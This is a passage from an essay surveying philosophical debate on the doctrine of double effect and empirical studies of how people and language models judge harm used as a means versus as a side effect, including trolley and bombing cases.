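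An extra wrong in the agent's attitude may not mean that the act needs a stronger justification, since a bad attitude might be a reason to think worse of the agent without affecting what the agent may do. Moschella (2023), in *Contextualizing, Clarifying, and Defending the Doctrine of Double Effect*, isolates this question with a pair of cases in which the person on the side track is a local politician whose policies the bystander thinks harmful. In one version, the bystander throws the switch only to save the five. In the other, the bystander also intends the politician's death, as a means of ending the policies. Moschella thinks the act is right in the first version and wrong in the second. Only in the first could the bystander honestly tell the politician's widower that politics had nothing to do with the decision.

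But it would be strange to tell a bystander who hates the politician to leave five people to die. Reibetanz raises a similar problem for Quinn. His argument implies that acts that seem permissible are wrong when people do them for the reasons he objects to.

### The objection that the victims are equally dead

For a consequentialist, two bombers who cause the same deaths and win the same advantage have acted equally well or badly. Henry Sidgwick, whom Gould quotes in *Rethinking Intention and Double Effect*, included under "intention" every consequence that an agent foresees as certain or probable. He held that people cannot escape responsibility for such consequences by pleading that they did not want them.

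Defenders of double effect can agree that the tactical bomber is responsible for the civilians he kills, which is why he needs a proportionate reason for killing them. They deny only that the same reason would justify the terror bomber in killing civilians.

McMahan replies that if it matters only how the victims fare, the difference between killing and letting die should disappear too. Suppose an innocent man's enemy is about to murder him. You could prevent this only by firing a gun whose recoil would break several of your bones, and McMahan assumes that this injury is serious enough to excuse you from saving him. But the man's organs could save several other people, and the enemy might damage them. So you accept the broken bones and shoot the man in the head yourself. He is no worse off than if you had done nothing, but most people would still think you acted wrongly.

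This argument works against critics such as Frances Kamm, who denies that the terror bomber's victims have a right that he act for a better reason but still thinks killing is often worse than letting die. A consistent consequentialist can avoid it by accepting that the shot is permissible.

Uwe Steinhoff argues that people see a moral difference between the two bombers only because the usual descriptions of them differ in more than intention. He prefers a different pair of cases. Alan takes money to burn down a building, knowing that someone inside will die. Bobby takes money to kill that person by burning down the building. Both regret the death, and Steinhoff finds them equally culpable. Moschella agrees but does not think this undermines double effect, because money could not justify the death in either case, as in Foot's story of the poisoned cooking oil. So a pair of cases, including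 any that researchers give to a model, can show whether intention makes a difference only if the good at stake is large enough to justify the harm as a side effect.

### The pilot who looks inward

Non-consequentialists can also accept Thomson's main objection. Suppose a pilot is ordered to bomb a munitions factory next to a children's hospital, and he asks whether he may do it. A follower of double effect would apparently have to answer that it depends on what he would intend. Thomson finds it absurd that the pilot should decide by "looking inward for the intention" with which he would drop the bombs.

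Thomson adds the case of Alfred, who wants to hasten his dying wife's death and buys what he takes to be poison but is in fact the only cure for her illness. She thinks it is surely permissible for him to give it to her. He would be gravely at fault for giving it with that intention, but his fault doesn't make the act impermissible.

In his half of Scanlon and Dancy's *Intention and Permissibility*, Scanlon explains why it is tempting to make the mistake of thinking that intention affects whether an act is permissible. Moral principles primarily guide people who are deciding what to do, but people also use them afterwards to criticise how someone decided. If a man breaks a promise for money, a critic can truly say that he gave too much weight to his own gain, but breaking the promise was wrong because he had promised.

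Scanlon treats bombing the same way. The rules of war permit deadly force only for a military objective, and only if the attackers take care to spare civilians and the losses are proportionate to the objective. Destroying a munitions plant is a military objective and demoralising civilians is not, so terror bombing lacks a justification whatever the pilot intends. A raid that destroys the plant and also demoralises the country is permissible if it would be permissible as a raid on the plant alone.

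Scanlon also has an explanation for cases about organs. A driver hears that a car carrying medicine to a dying man has broken down nearby. The driver may leave it to help another car, which is carrying medicine to five people. But he may not leave it so that the man's organs can be used to save five people who need transplants. Scanlon thinks that other people's need for a man's organs cannot cancel the duty to rescue him, because each person has a special claim over his own body. This is close to Quinn's complaint about treating people as available, but it does not refer to the driver's intention.

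McMahan replies that people who think intentions matter have never recommended introspection. A pilot who wants to act rightly usually has no settled intention until he has decided whether the raid is permissible. A terror bomber already intends to kill civilians, but he can still ask whether he may drop the bombs for that purpose, and McMahan would answer no.

Similarly, McMahan first answers that Alfred may give his wife the medicine, but not with the intention of killing her. Alfred's false belief complicates this answer, because he has no acceptable reason to give her the medicine while he thinks it is poison. McMahan concludes that "permissible" has several senses, relative to the facts, the evidence or the agent's beliefs, and that the question about Alfred has no single answer.

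In later work, Scanlon objected that people can choose what to do but not what to see as a reason. McMahan thinks this objection would also permit conduct that is clearly wrong. A man might be able to save a stranger easily but gain nothing by it and not see the stranger's need as a reason. He has no other reason to help, so he cannot choose to. If permissibility applies only to what people can choose, he does nothing wrong by letting the stranger die.

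Moschella asks why the rules of war should count munitions plants but not civilian morale as legitimate targets. Scanlon takes these rules for granted, and unless he can justify them without appealing to intention, he may only have moved the distinction between intended and foreseen harm into the rules. This criticism seems fair for his discussion of bombing, but less so for his discussion of organs, where he does offer a reason.

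Some defenders change or restate the principle to avoid Thomson's objection. William FitzPatrick (2003), in *Acts, intentions, and moral permissibility*, argues that the objection rests on a misunderstanding of how intention enters into double effect, and he reformulates the principle by distinguishing types of act from particular instances of them. Frugé (2019), in *Possible intentions and the doctrine of double effect*, considers the intentions agents could have instead of those they do have. Roughly, the pilot could then look at a map to see whether anyone would have a good enough reason to drop these bombs that did not depend on the children's deaths.

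A principle of this kind would still distinguish the switch from the footbridge, because nobody could push the man to save the five without meaning to involve him. But it would not distinguish Moschella's two bystanders, since saving the five is a good reason for throwing the switch in both versions. Researchers who test models should therefore separate pairs of cases that differ in how the harm comes about from pairs that differ only in the agent's private purpose. The second kind tests the claim that Thomson and Scanlon reject, whereas many critics of double effect also care about how the harm comes about.

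### Whether other principles do the work

Nancy Davis and Alison McIntyre make a different objection, summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Proportionality requires a sufficient reason for causing the harm but does not specify which reasons are sufficient. Applying it requires more specific principles, for example that a surgeon may run a deadly risk with a patient who would otherwise certainly die. Davis and McIntyre argue that these principles provide the whole justification, and that calling the harm a side effect adds nothing to it.

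The encyclopedia adds a historical explanation of why the cases seem to belong together. Self-defence, dangerous surgery and turning the trolley all look like violations to someone who starts with an absolute ban on killing. Narrowing the ban to *intentional* killing appears to permit all of them, but they may have little in common beyond being exceptions to the ban.

Moschella defends double effect but accepts some of this. In her view, we usually can't judge proportionality by adding up goods, because goods such as life, knowledge and friendship have no common scale. A side effect is proportionate if accepting it violates no other moral norm, and the norm that matters most is usually fairness. To test for fairness, she suggests that the bomber ask whether he would still attack if the target stood next to a camp holding his own country's prisoners of war. Double effect adds that some harms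 are always wrong to intend, even when the act would otherwise be fair.

This reply has a drawback. Moschella, like Boyle, has a strict view of intention, so she thinks that whoever pushes the man off the footbridge does not intend his death. She condemns the push because it is unfair to force him to stop the trolley with his body. So in the best-known example, fairness rather than double effect explains why the act is wrong, as Davis and McIntyre would predict.

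Their objection is less convincing where the specific principles seem to need explaining. McMahan gives the example of the moral difference between terrorism and a just war that kills innocent people as a side effect. He thinks few moral intuitions are as widely shared as the belief in this difference, and that critics who rely on intuitions elsewhere should be able to account for it. Thomson is willing to weaken the distinction, suggesting that terror bombing may be wrong because it is mostly, or even always, unnecessary for any acceptable purpose in war. If so, it does not differ in principle from tactical bombing, which is also wrong when unnecessary.

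### Thomson's change of mind about the switch

In 2008, Thomson withdrew her verdict that the bystander in the switch case may turn the trolley, which had made the two trolley cases puzzling. Shaver (2011), in *Thomson's Trolley Switch*, reconstructs her argument from a case in which the bystander can do nothing, turn the trolley onto one person, or turn it onto himself. She argues that morality does not require him to sacrifice himself, but that if he is unwilling to do so, he may not sacrifice someone else instead.

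In the ordinary switch case, the bystander cannot turn the trolley onto himself. If he would have been unwilling to do so, Thomson thinks he cannot decently regard himself as entitled to sacrifice the other person. If he would have been willing, he still lacks the other person's consent, and he is permitted to do nothing instead. So he may not turn the trolley in either case.

On this view, pushing the man and throwing the switch are both wrong, because killing is worse than letting die. That leaves no difference between the verdicts for double effect to explain. Thomson still holds that Foot's driver must turn the trolley, because he kills someone whatever he does.

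Shaver is not convinced. Someone who would refuse to suffer a blackened toenail to save five lives could hardly feel entitled to blacken another person's, but should still do so to save the five. As for consent, most people thought that the bystander was permitted to throw the switch even though they knew that the person on the side track had not agreed to die.

Thomson's argument also fits badly with her claim that intentions are irrelevant, because what a bystander would have been willing to do is a fact about him, just as his intentions are. Shaver considers a version that avoids this problem, in which the bystander may impose a harm only if morality would have required him to bear it himself. But he thinks people are more confident that the bystander may flip the switch than they are in the principle that implies he may not.

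### Absolutist and non-absolutist versions

Some absolutist defenders of double effect also deny that it permits turning the trolley. The encyclopedia cites Anscombe as an example. Two quantities show how the absolutists' view differs from Quinn's.

Let *S* be the smallest benefit that would justify causing a certain harm as a side effect, and *M* the smallest that would justify causing it as a means. Critics who think the distinction irrelevant hold that *M* = *S* if nothing else differs. Non-absolutists hold that *M* is larger than *S*, but finite. Absolutists hold that for some harms, such as the death of an innocent person, no benefit is large enough. (The notation suits Quinn better than Moschella, who doubts that benefits of different kinds have a common measure.)

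Moschella gives three reasons for thinking that absolute bans can apply only to what people intend. First, what people choose shapes their character in a way that side effects do not. Second, their choices are fully within their control, while the results depend partly on other people and on luck. Third, nobody can avoid every harm they foresee. Moschella neglects her friends if she stays home to write a paper, but going out to dinner means neglecting the paper. These are good reasons for limiting absolute bans to intended harm, but they do not show that any ban is absolute, which Moschella leaves to a broader theory of natural law.

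Her version forbids intending to kill even an unjust attacker, and it makes no exception for victims who consent. Nelkin and Rickless, by contrast, think it can be permissible to intend serious harm to an unjust attacker.

A model whose verdict changes with the stakes isn't necessarily inconsistent. Suppose it forbids pushing one man to save five people but permits pushing him to save five million. An absolutist who counts the push as intended killing would reject the second answer, but a non-absolutist could accept both.

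### What a test can show when moralists disagree

Philosophers have defended three of the four possible pairs of verdicts on the trolley cases:

| Throwing the switch | Pushing the man | Who accepts both verdicts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Permissible | Wrong | McMahan, Moschella, and Thomson in 1985 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Thomson in 2008 |
| Permissible | Permissible | Consequentialists who count only the lives lost |
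| Wrong | Permissible | None of these |

So a model that gives the same verdict on both cases, like one that treats the two power cuts alike, is not defective for that reason alone. A test can show that a model's answers are inconsistent with one another or with a principle the model claims to follow. Concluding that the model is morally mistaken also requires a moral premise, which the test does not supply.

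The wording of the question also matters. If a researcher changes only the bomber's purpose, Thomson and Scanlon would expect the same answer to "May he drop the bombs?" but could accept a different answer to "Is he a bad person for dropping them?". A test that asks whether the bomber "did wrong" doesn't distinguish between these questions. A model asked by a pilot for advice is in the position Thomson describes, and it would be a mistake to give it a lower score for considering the facts of the situation without asking about his motives.

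Some findings would count against a model on every view discussed here. One is that it forbids the switch but permits the push (the last row of the table), provided that it does so across different wordings. A consequentialist who counts lives has no reason to judge the cases this way, and neither does anyone who objects to using people or to killing them.

A model is inconsistent if its judgments about what is permissible change with the labels or order of the answers, since nobody thinks these affect permissibility. To test for this, the researcher has to ask the model whether an act is permissible, not just which option it would choose. If both options are permissible, the model may pick either one, so its choices could vary from run to run without inconsistency.

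Approving unnecessary harm would also count against a model. Thomson thinks it is wrong to kill even a villainous attacker if shouting a threat would stop him. Scanlon's rules of war require care to keep civilian casualties low, Moschella's tactical bomber attacks when fewer people are nearby, and a consequentialist would prefer the less harmful option. On all these views, then, a model makes a moral mistake if it approves a deadly raid when a harmless one would work equally well. Approving a raid on the button factory because the deaths would be "only a side effect" would be a similar mistake. The moral premise behind both judgments is one that these views agree on.

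Incoherence is a problem whichever theory is true. For example, a model might state that intention never affects permissibility, then condemn the push *because* the pusher intends the man's death. Judgements of intention are hard to interpret, however, because people are more likely to call a result intentional when they disapprove of it, and a model may do the same. If it calls the death intended only after condemning the act, the intention may not be its reason for condemning it.

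## Means and side effects in controlled tests of models

A model that condemns pushing a man off a footbridge but accepts diverting a trolley may be responding to whether the death is a means of saving others or a side effect. It may also be responding to the physical act of pushing, or repeating what it has read about these two famous cases. To find out which, a researcher needs pairs of stories that differ only in whether the harm is a means or a side effect. Psychologists used such pairs to study people long before anyone tried them on language models.

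### How people judge harm used as a means

Cushman, Young and Hauser (2006), in *The Role of Conscious Reasoning and Intuition in Moral Judgment*, analysed how 332 visitors to a website rated what the main character did in stories about life and death. The scale ran from 1 (forbidden) through 4 (permissible) to 7 (obligatory). Of the eighteen pairs of stories, six compared harm as a means with harm as a side effect, six compared acting with failing to act, and six compared harm with and without physical contact.

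Four of the stories involve a runaway boxcar heading for five people:

| Character | What he does | Role of the harm | Physical contact |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Frank | Pushes a man off a footbridge into the boxcar's path to slow it down | Means | Yes |
| Evan | Pulls a lever that drops the man into the boxcar's path to slow it down | Means | No |
| Jeff | Leaves alone a lever that would keep the man from falling, so that he slows the boxcar down | Means | No |
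| Dennis | Pulls a lever that sends the boxcar onto a side track and also drops the man in front of it there | Side effect | No |

Evan's and Dennis's cases differ in whether the harm is a means or a side effect, and participants rated Dennis's act 0.50 points more permissible. Frank's and Evan's cases differ in physical contact, and participants rated Evan's act 1.07 points more permissible. Frank's and Dennis's cases differ in both ways, roughly as the standard footbridge and switch cases do. The gap between them was 1.57 points, and about two thirds of it came from the push. Any test of a model that uses only the footbridge and switch cases can't separate the two effects.

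Participants judged harm as a means to be significantly worse than harm as a side effect in all six pairs that tested the distinction, but the gap ranged from 0.24 to 1.12 points and averaged a little under half a point. The gap between acting and failing to act averaged about 0.9. The effect of the means distinction is therefore modest and depends a lot on the story. Cushman (2014), in *The Psychological Origins of the Doctrine of Double Effect*, describes the distinction as a consistent feature of human moral judgement, but says that most psychological theories treat it as an accidental by-product of how the mind works, which may give philosophers some reason to question it.

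Cushman and colleagues also showed participants both stories of a pair side by side, reminded them which act they had judged more permissible, and asked them why. A justification counted as sufficient if it mentioned a real difference between the stories that could account for the person's ratings. Justifications were sufficient in 81% of cases for pairs about acting and failing to act, but in only 32% for pairs about means and side effects. In another 22% of the latter cases, people admitted they were unsure how to justify their answers, and in 17% they denied any moral difference between two acts they had just rated differently; some said they must have pressed the wrong button.

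A quarter of these people had some formal education in moral philosophy. In the terms used for models, they showed sensitivity but little coherence. A model that gives the expected verdicts but cannot explain them therefore does about as well as most people, and a model that fluently explains its verdicts by citing double effect would be unlike most people.

### Building dilemmas from causal graphs

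Eighteen pairs are enough for a psychology experiment but few for testing a model, which may behave oddly on one story and normally on the next. Fränken, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) tried to produce controlled dilemmas in bulk for the OffTheRails benchmark, described in *Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models*. The models they tested, GPT-4 and Claude 2, are now outdated, but the design is still a clear example of how to vary the role of a harm.

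They began with causal graphs, diagrams in which arrows run from causes to effects. If the harm is a means, the graph is a chain:

action → harm → good result

If the harm is a side effect, the action is a common cause of both results:

harm ← action → good result

Deleting the harm from each graph applies the failure test. The good result still follows in the common-cause graph, but not in the chain, where it depends on the harm.

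Fränken and colleagues also varied whether the harm was *evitable* and whether the agent acted to bring it about or failed to prevent it. A harm is evitable if it depends on what the agent does, and *inevitable* if some outside cause would produce it anyway. Combining these two variables with the two causal structures gives eight versions of each scenario, so fifty scenarios gave 400 test items.

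GPT-4 first filled in a template with an agent, an action, a harm the action requires, a good result, another cause of the harm that somebody could prevent, and an outside cause that nobody could prevent. It then wrote sentences for each combination of action and whether the harm was avoidable. The researchers combined the pieces into stories.

One scenario is about Noor, an architect who can renovate a city park. She must temporarily deprive residents of a recreational space they love as a means of improving the facilities, and the loss inconveniences and disappoints them. Noor renovates the park in both the evitable and inevitable versions. In the evitable version, residents would keep the space if she left the park alone. In the inevitable version, they would lose it anyway because of a city mandate for construction. In the version about failing to act, a colleague can renovate the park,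 and Noor could prevent it but doesn't.

This example labels the harm as a means, but the facts of the story hardly support that label. The residents' disappointment does nothing to improve the facilities. The renovation would have gone just as well if they had all been away on holiday, so the harm is a side effect under the failure test. One could reply that closing the park is a necessary step and is the same thing as depriving people of it, but that reply raises the closeness problem again. Participants who rated the act as less permissible may have been responding partly to the words "as a means to".

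### What people and models answered

Before comparing the means and side-effect versions, Fränken and colleagues checked that the harms were equally bad in both. Eighty people rated harms and benefits from ten scenarios on a seven-point scale, and their ratings did not differ credibly between versions. If GPT-4 had written worse harms for the means versions, that difference could have explained a lower permissibility rating.

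In the main experiment, a hundred people each judged sixteen stories from the same ten scenarios. They rated how far they agreed, from 1 to 5, that what the agent did was morally permissible and that the agent intended the negative outcome. Fränken and colleagues estimated these differences, with 95% credible intervals in brackets:

| Comparison | Permissibility | Intention |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Means minus side effect | −0.09 [−0.16, −0.03] | 0.19 [0.11, 0.27] |
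| Evitable minus inevitable | −0.24 [−0.31, −0.18] | 0.33 [0.25, 0.41] |
| Acting minus failing to act | 0.08 [0.02, 0.15] | 0.03 [−0.06, 0.11] |

People found harm as a means slightly less permissible and slightly more intended than harm as a side effect, as double effect predicts. But 0.09 points on a five-point scale is a tiny difference, much smaller than the gaps in the boxcar stories.

The last row does not quite match the description by Fränken and colleagues, who report that acting rather than failing to act had no credible effect. That is right for intention, but the interval for permissibility excludes zero, which is the standard they set for their own predictions. It would be more accurate to say that their prediction failed and that there was a small effect in the opposite direction, with participants finding acting slightly *more* permissible. The researchers point out that in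 their stories about failing to act, a second person does the harm, unlike in stories where the agent leaves nature alone. This may have changed what participants thought they were judging.

Both models showed the same broad pattern as people. GPT-4 answered each item twenty times and Claude 2 five times. On average, both rated harm as a means less permissible and more intended than harm as a side effect. The same was true of avoidable harm compared with inevitable harm. Neither model clearly distinguished acting from failing to act. The two models' permissibility ratings correlated at 0.63, but their intention ratings correlated at only 0.30. When asked about intention, the models often declined to take a side or gave the lowest rating. This looks like a tendency to avoid accusing anyone, and it makes their intention ratings weak evidence of what they judged the agent to intend.

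The experiment used only a small part of the 400 items. People and models judged ten of the fifty scenarios, and only in versions with mild harms and mild benefits, because earlier work had found that severe harm overshadowed the other factors. Using mild cases is a sensible way to detect a small effect, but double effect is a principle about grave harm. It was not meant to forbid harms as minor as losing a park for a few weeks, even when they are used as a means.

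When Fränken and colleagues asked GPT-4 to write both versions of a scenario in a single answer, it did not reliably distinguish means from side effects, so they had to request each version separately, with a human supervising the first stage. GPT-4 could rate a story differently when the text stated which structure it had, but had trouble producing the two structures itself. This suggests that its ratings depended more on that statement than on working out how the harm contributed to the good result, so a stronger test would leave the statement out.

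### Whether the verdict comes before the judgement of intention

Double effect requires one to first establish whether the harm was intended and then use the answer to judge the act. But people may reason in the opposite order. The philosopher Joshua Knobe showed in 2003 that people are more likely to say someone caused a result intentionally when they disapprove of the result. This is now called the Knobe effect, although Gilbert Harman had noticed the pattern in 1976.

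The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the Knobe effect with another trolley case. An agent diverts a trolley onto a side track to spare a rare wildflower, killing a workman there. People show the effect if they say that this agent intended the workman's death, but that a bystander who diverts the trolley to save five people only foresees the death of the one. The death plays the same part in both plans, since it does nothing to help save the flower or the five people. The obvious difference is that killing someone for a flower is outrageous.

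This is a problem for double effect as an explanation of moral judgement. If disapproval leads people to call harms intended, then judgements of wrongness and intention will be correlated even if intention has no bearing on what is wrong. People would then be using the distinction to describe verdicts they had already reached, so it could not be a neutral reason for those verdicts.

The results from OffTheRails do not rule this out. Lower permissibility together with higher intention is what double effect predicts, but it is also what one would expect if something else in the means stories put people off and their ratings of intention followed. The evitability results make this more plausible. Whether the city would have closed the park anyway has no bearing on whether Noor *aims* to deprive anybody of it, yet evitability changed people's ratings of intention more than the causal structure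 did. Perhaps participants blamed Noor more for a harm she could have avoided, and blame raised the intention rating. (They could also have reasoned that someone who causes an avoidable harm is more likely to want it.)

Defenders of double effect have several replies. Fitzpatrick notes that researchers still debate whether verdicts influence judgements of intention. Even if they do, he argues, judgements of intention can also influence verdicts. He also suggests that people's explicit answers about intention may come from a different process than the unconscious attributions of intention that shape their verdicts. Cushman and Young (2011) provide some support for the order that double effect requires. They found that the difference between means and side effects also changes people's non-moral judgements of a situation, and they found evidence that it affects moral judgement through these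 non-moral judgements.

The wording of the question may also explain part of the effect. "Did he do it intentionally?" can mean "Was that his aim?" or "Did he do it knowingly, without caring?" Somebody who answers yes in the second sense can still consistently say that the harm was a side effect.

A defender of double effect can also point out that the principle rules out the wildflower rescue regardless of the Knobe effect. A flower is not a serious enough reason to kill a man, so the act fails the proportionality condition even though the death is only foreseen. On this view, people who call the death intended are right that the act is wrong, but they misapply the condition about intention to reach that conclusion. This seems correct as a defence of the principle, but it is less help to anyone who uses ordinary judgements about intention as evidence for the principle, because those judgements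 may already depend on whether people think the act is wrong.

### The Knobe effect before and after fine-tuning

Language models could pick up the same habit from human writing or human feedback. In *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability*, Raimondi, Dalbagno and Gabbrielli (2025) looked for it in three families of small open models, using 80 scenarios in which an agent knows about a side effect but does not care about it. The side effect is harmful in 40 scenarios and beneficial in the other 40. In one of the harmful cases, Bill releases a gadget to meet a deadline, knowing it will kill babies, and the model rates from 0 to 10 whether he intentionally caused their deaths. The size of the Knobe effect is the average rating for harmful side effects minus the average for beneficial ones.

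Each model went through the scenarios 283 times, with some randomness in its answers. Raimondi and colleagues compared the pretrained version of each model with its fine-tuned version:

| Model | Gap when pretrained | Gap after fine-tuning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.05 | 1.70 |
| Gemma 2 2B | −0.09 | 3.08 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.06 | 1.67 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.24 | 1.60 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.51 | 3.83 |
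| Gemma 2 27B | 0.39 | 6.07 |

For comparison, an earlier study of people found a gap of 3.15 points on the same scale, with averages of 7.62 for harmful side effects and 4.47 for beneficial ones. Only 22 people took part, and they judged 20 of the 80 scenarios, so this is a rough benchmark. Still, the largest Gemma model's gap is nearly twice as large.

Raimondi and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning induces the bias. The table shows that the gap appears after fine-tuning, but the pretrained models may not have been judging the scenarios at all. In the three mid-sized ones, the average rating over forty scenarios had a standard deviation of about 0.6 between runs, close to the 0.5 expected if each rating were a random whole number from 0 to 10. A model that answers almost at random will show no Knobe effect, and no sensitivity to anything else. Fine-tuning may therefore have taught the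 models to answer the question, which made visible a bias they had already learned from human text. Raimondi and colleagues also suggest that fine-tuning amplifies asymmetries that were latent in the pretrained model.

The researchers also tried to find where in the network the effect arises. Each layer of these models adds its results to a running set of numbers called the residual stream. At each layer, they recorded these numbers at the last position of the prompt, averaged them separately over the harmful and the beneficial scenarios, and took the difference. The difference was small at every layer of the pretrained models but large in the middle and later layers of the fine-tuned models.

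This difference does not show that those layers cause the biased ratings, since they might only encode that dead babies are bad. To test for a causal role, the researchers used layer patching. They ran a scenario through the pretrained model, copied its residual stream at one layer into the fine-tuned model, and let the fine-tuned model finish the computation. They repeated this for every layer. Patching the most effective layer reduced the gap from 1.60 to 0.00 in Llama 3.1 8B, from 1.67 to 0.00 in Mistral, and from 3.83 to 0.03 in Gemma 2 9B.

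The residual stream at a layer carries everything the earlier layers have computed, so replacing it discards all of the fine-tuned model's computation up to that point. The result is a hybrid with pretrained lower layers and fine-tuned upper ones. The experiment shows that the upper layers do not produce the gap from the pretrained model's activations, but it does not show that a single layer contains the bias.

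The patch lowered average accuracy on four general benchmarks by only about one percentage point, but Mistral's score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, fell from 56% to 46%. More importantly for double effect, none of the four benchmarks tests whether the patched model can still recognise a harm that somebody actually intends. This matters because a patch that made the model ignore intent altogether would also close the gap.

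The scenarios are useful even without the patching because they keep the agent's plan fixed and change only how good or bad the result is. A researcher testing a model on double effect could do the same by changing only whether the beneficiary is the wildflower or the five people. If the model's answer about intention changes with the beneficiary, the researcher cannot conclude that intention explains its verdicts on the two cases.

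### Lethal harms and the models of 2026

Nobody appears to have published a test that compares lethal harm as a means with lethal harm as a side effect, keeps everything else fixed, and includes models released in 2026. Three studies from 2026 each have part of what such a test would need.

*How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026) tested five recent models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5, on 100 scenarios. Fifteen were trolley-type scenarios, including the loop case and a double-effect case, which are suitable for comparing means with side effects. The paper reports no such comparison because it examined whether extra reasoning changes verdicts. On ten pairs of paraphrased scenarios, every model gave the same verdict to both wordings in at least nine pairs. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to make the comparison, since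 the verdicts were far more stable than the workplace dilemmas of Libert and colleagues would suggest, but ten pairs are too few to settle the matter.

A bigger obstacle is that the classic cases are, as Madur warns, almost certainly in the training data of all five models. One of the answers he prints supports this. GPT-5.5 answered that diverting the trolley is permissible partly because it does not use the worker as directly as some other trolley cases do, although the prompt had not asked about other trolley cases. It then gave the principle of choosing whichever option loses the fewest lives, which would also permit using a person as a means.

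In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) ran controlled tests, but they did not vary whether the harm was a means or a side effect. They took dilemmas in which the only way to help is to break a moral rule, then spelled out the benefits of breaking the rule, described the victims' suffering vividly, or replaced strangers with family. Nearly all of the 22 models became more willing to break the rule, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points. Models that agreed with people about the original dilemmas did not necessarily respond to the changes as people did. This is a good reason to test double effect with pairs of cases that differ only in whether the harm is a means or a side effect, since a model can agree with people about the footbridge case and still not change its judgment as they do when the man's death becomes a side effect.

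*Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a controlled test of how models judge harm as a means and as a side effect. It uses 23 dilemmas written for the study, nine of which trade some people's lives against others'. Each dilemma has eight versions, which cover every combination of harm as a means or a side effect, direct or indirect force, and personal gain or no gain for the agent. The models were given each dilemma either as text or as an image of the scene with the description printed in it, and had to choose whether to act. All six models, including Llama 3.2 90B, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, predate 2026.

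When the dilemmas were presented as text, most models were less willing to act if the harm was a means rather than a side effect. For Llama the effect was −0.42 in log odds. If that is the difference between the two versions of a dilemma, a model that acts half the time when the harm is a side effect would act about 40% of the time when it is a means. When Llama saw the same dilemmas as images, the effect was +0.06, so it was no longer more reluctant to act when the harm was a means. GPT-4o mini showed no significant effect with text, and with images it was slightly more willing to act when the harm was a means (+0.15).

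Presenting the same dilemma as a picture gives no moral reason to change how means and side effects are weighed. Llama is therefore inconsistent, because it is sensitive to the distinction in text but does not treat it the same way in pictures. It is less clear how far this applies to killing, because the estimates pool all 23 dilemmas, including conflicts about fairness, loyalty and authority in which nobody has to die.

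## The switch and footbridge cases and what they can show

Researchers often start with the switch and footbridge cases to test whether a model distinguishes means from side effects, partly because many human answers are available for comparison. *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) analysed the choices of 70,000 visitors to a website. On average across countries, 81% would sacrifice one person in the switch case, 72% in the loop case, where the diverted trolley stops only because it hits a man, and 51% in the footbridge case. The order was the same in every country. The percentages are less reliable than the order because the visitors were self-selected and about a third were young, college-educated men. *Beyond Trolleyology* describes a study of 45 countries by Bago and colleagues, who also found that people preferred the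 switch to the push in every country.

As the boxcar stories showed, however, the footbridge case involves both a push and the use of a person as a means. It is also worded differently from the switch case. "Push a stranger off a footbridge" describes an assault in almost any context, while "pull the lever" is innocuous, so a harm-averse model could react to the wording alone. It could also be repeating the usual verdicts from its training data.

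### Pushing people and using them

In *Pushing Moral Buttons*, Greene, Cushman and colleagues (2009) tried to separate these factors in people. They defined *personal force* as force that comes from the agent's own muscles and acts directly on the victim. Pushing someone with a pole involves personal force without physical contact, while pressing a switch to drop someone through a trapdoor involves neither.

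In one experiment, each participant judged one of four versions of the footbridge case. The agent pushed a workman with his hands, pushed him with a pole, used a switch beside him to open a trapdoor, or opened the trapdoor from a distance. Personal force made a significant difference to the ratings, but distance and physical contact did not. Participants rated the push with the pole about 0.4 standard deviations less acceptable than the trapdoor with the switch nearby. Greene and colleagues concluded that personal force explained the effect that Cushman had attributed to physical contact in an earlier study.

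The workman's body stops the trolley in all four versions. To find out whether force also matters when the harm is a side effect, the researchers compared four more cases:

| | Harm as a means | Harm as a side effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **No personal force** | The trolley goes onto a loop, where a man's body stops it | The trolley goes onto a loop, kills a man, and a weight behind him stops it |
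| **Personal force** | The agent pushes a man off a narrow bridge to get to a switch | The agent runs across the bridge to a switch and knocks the man off on the way |

Participants rated the deliberate push on the narrow bridge significantly lower than each of the other three cases, which did not differ significantly from one another. Personal force and the use of harm as a means each seemed to matter only when the other was present.

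One can object to how Greene and colleagues classify the push, because the agent needs the man on the narrow bridge out of the way, much as Jack needed Sam out of the library, but doesn't need him hurt. On the failure test, his death is therefore a side effect whether the agent pushes him or runs into him. The researchers concede that the push is necessary but that the harm, strictly speaking, is not.

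Their reanalysis of 19 stories from Cushman's study avoids relying on this one case, and it is kinder to double effect. On that study's seven-point scale of permissibility, the average ratings were:

| | Harm as a means | Harm as a side effect | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **No personal force** | 3.58 | 4.25 | 0.67 |
| **Personal force** | 2.92 | 4.53 | 1.61 |

Here the role of the harm mattered even without personal force, though less than half as much as with it. The website answers fit this pattern. Compared with the switch case, support was 9 points lower in the loop case, where nobody is pushed, and 30 points lower in the footbridge case.

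Some philosophers defend double effect because it fits our intuitions. Greene and colleagues think it is awkward for them that those intuitions also depend on muscular force, which hardly anyone thinks is morally important. This dependence also makes it harder to use human answers as a standard for models. A model that matched people exactly would object to harming someone as a means mostly when that person is pushed, so it would not apply double effect consistently.

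### Four wordings of the same question

In *Does a smarter ChatGPT become more utilitarian?*, Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl (2026) put both cases to two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1-mini. o1-mini is a *reasoning model*, which works through intermediate steps before it answers. GPT-4o endorsed the switch in 41.5% of its answers and o1-mini in 99.2%. GPT-4o never endorsed the push, while o1-mini endorsed it 40.1% of the time. Pfeffer and colleagues concluded that as ChatGPT becomes more capable, its answers become decisively more utilitarian.

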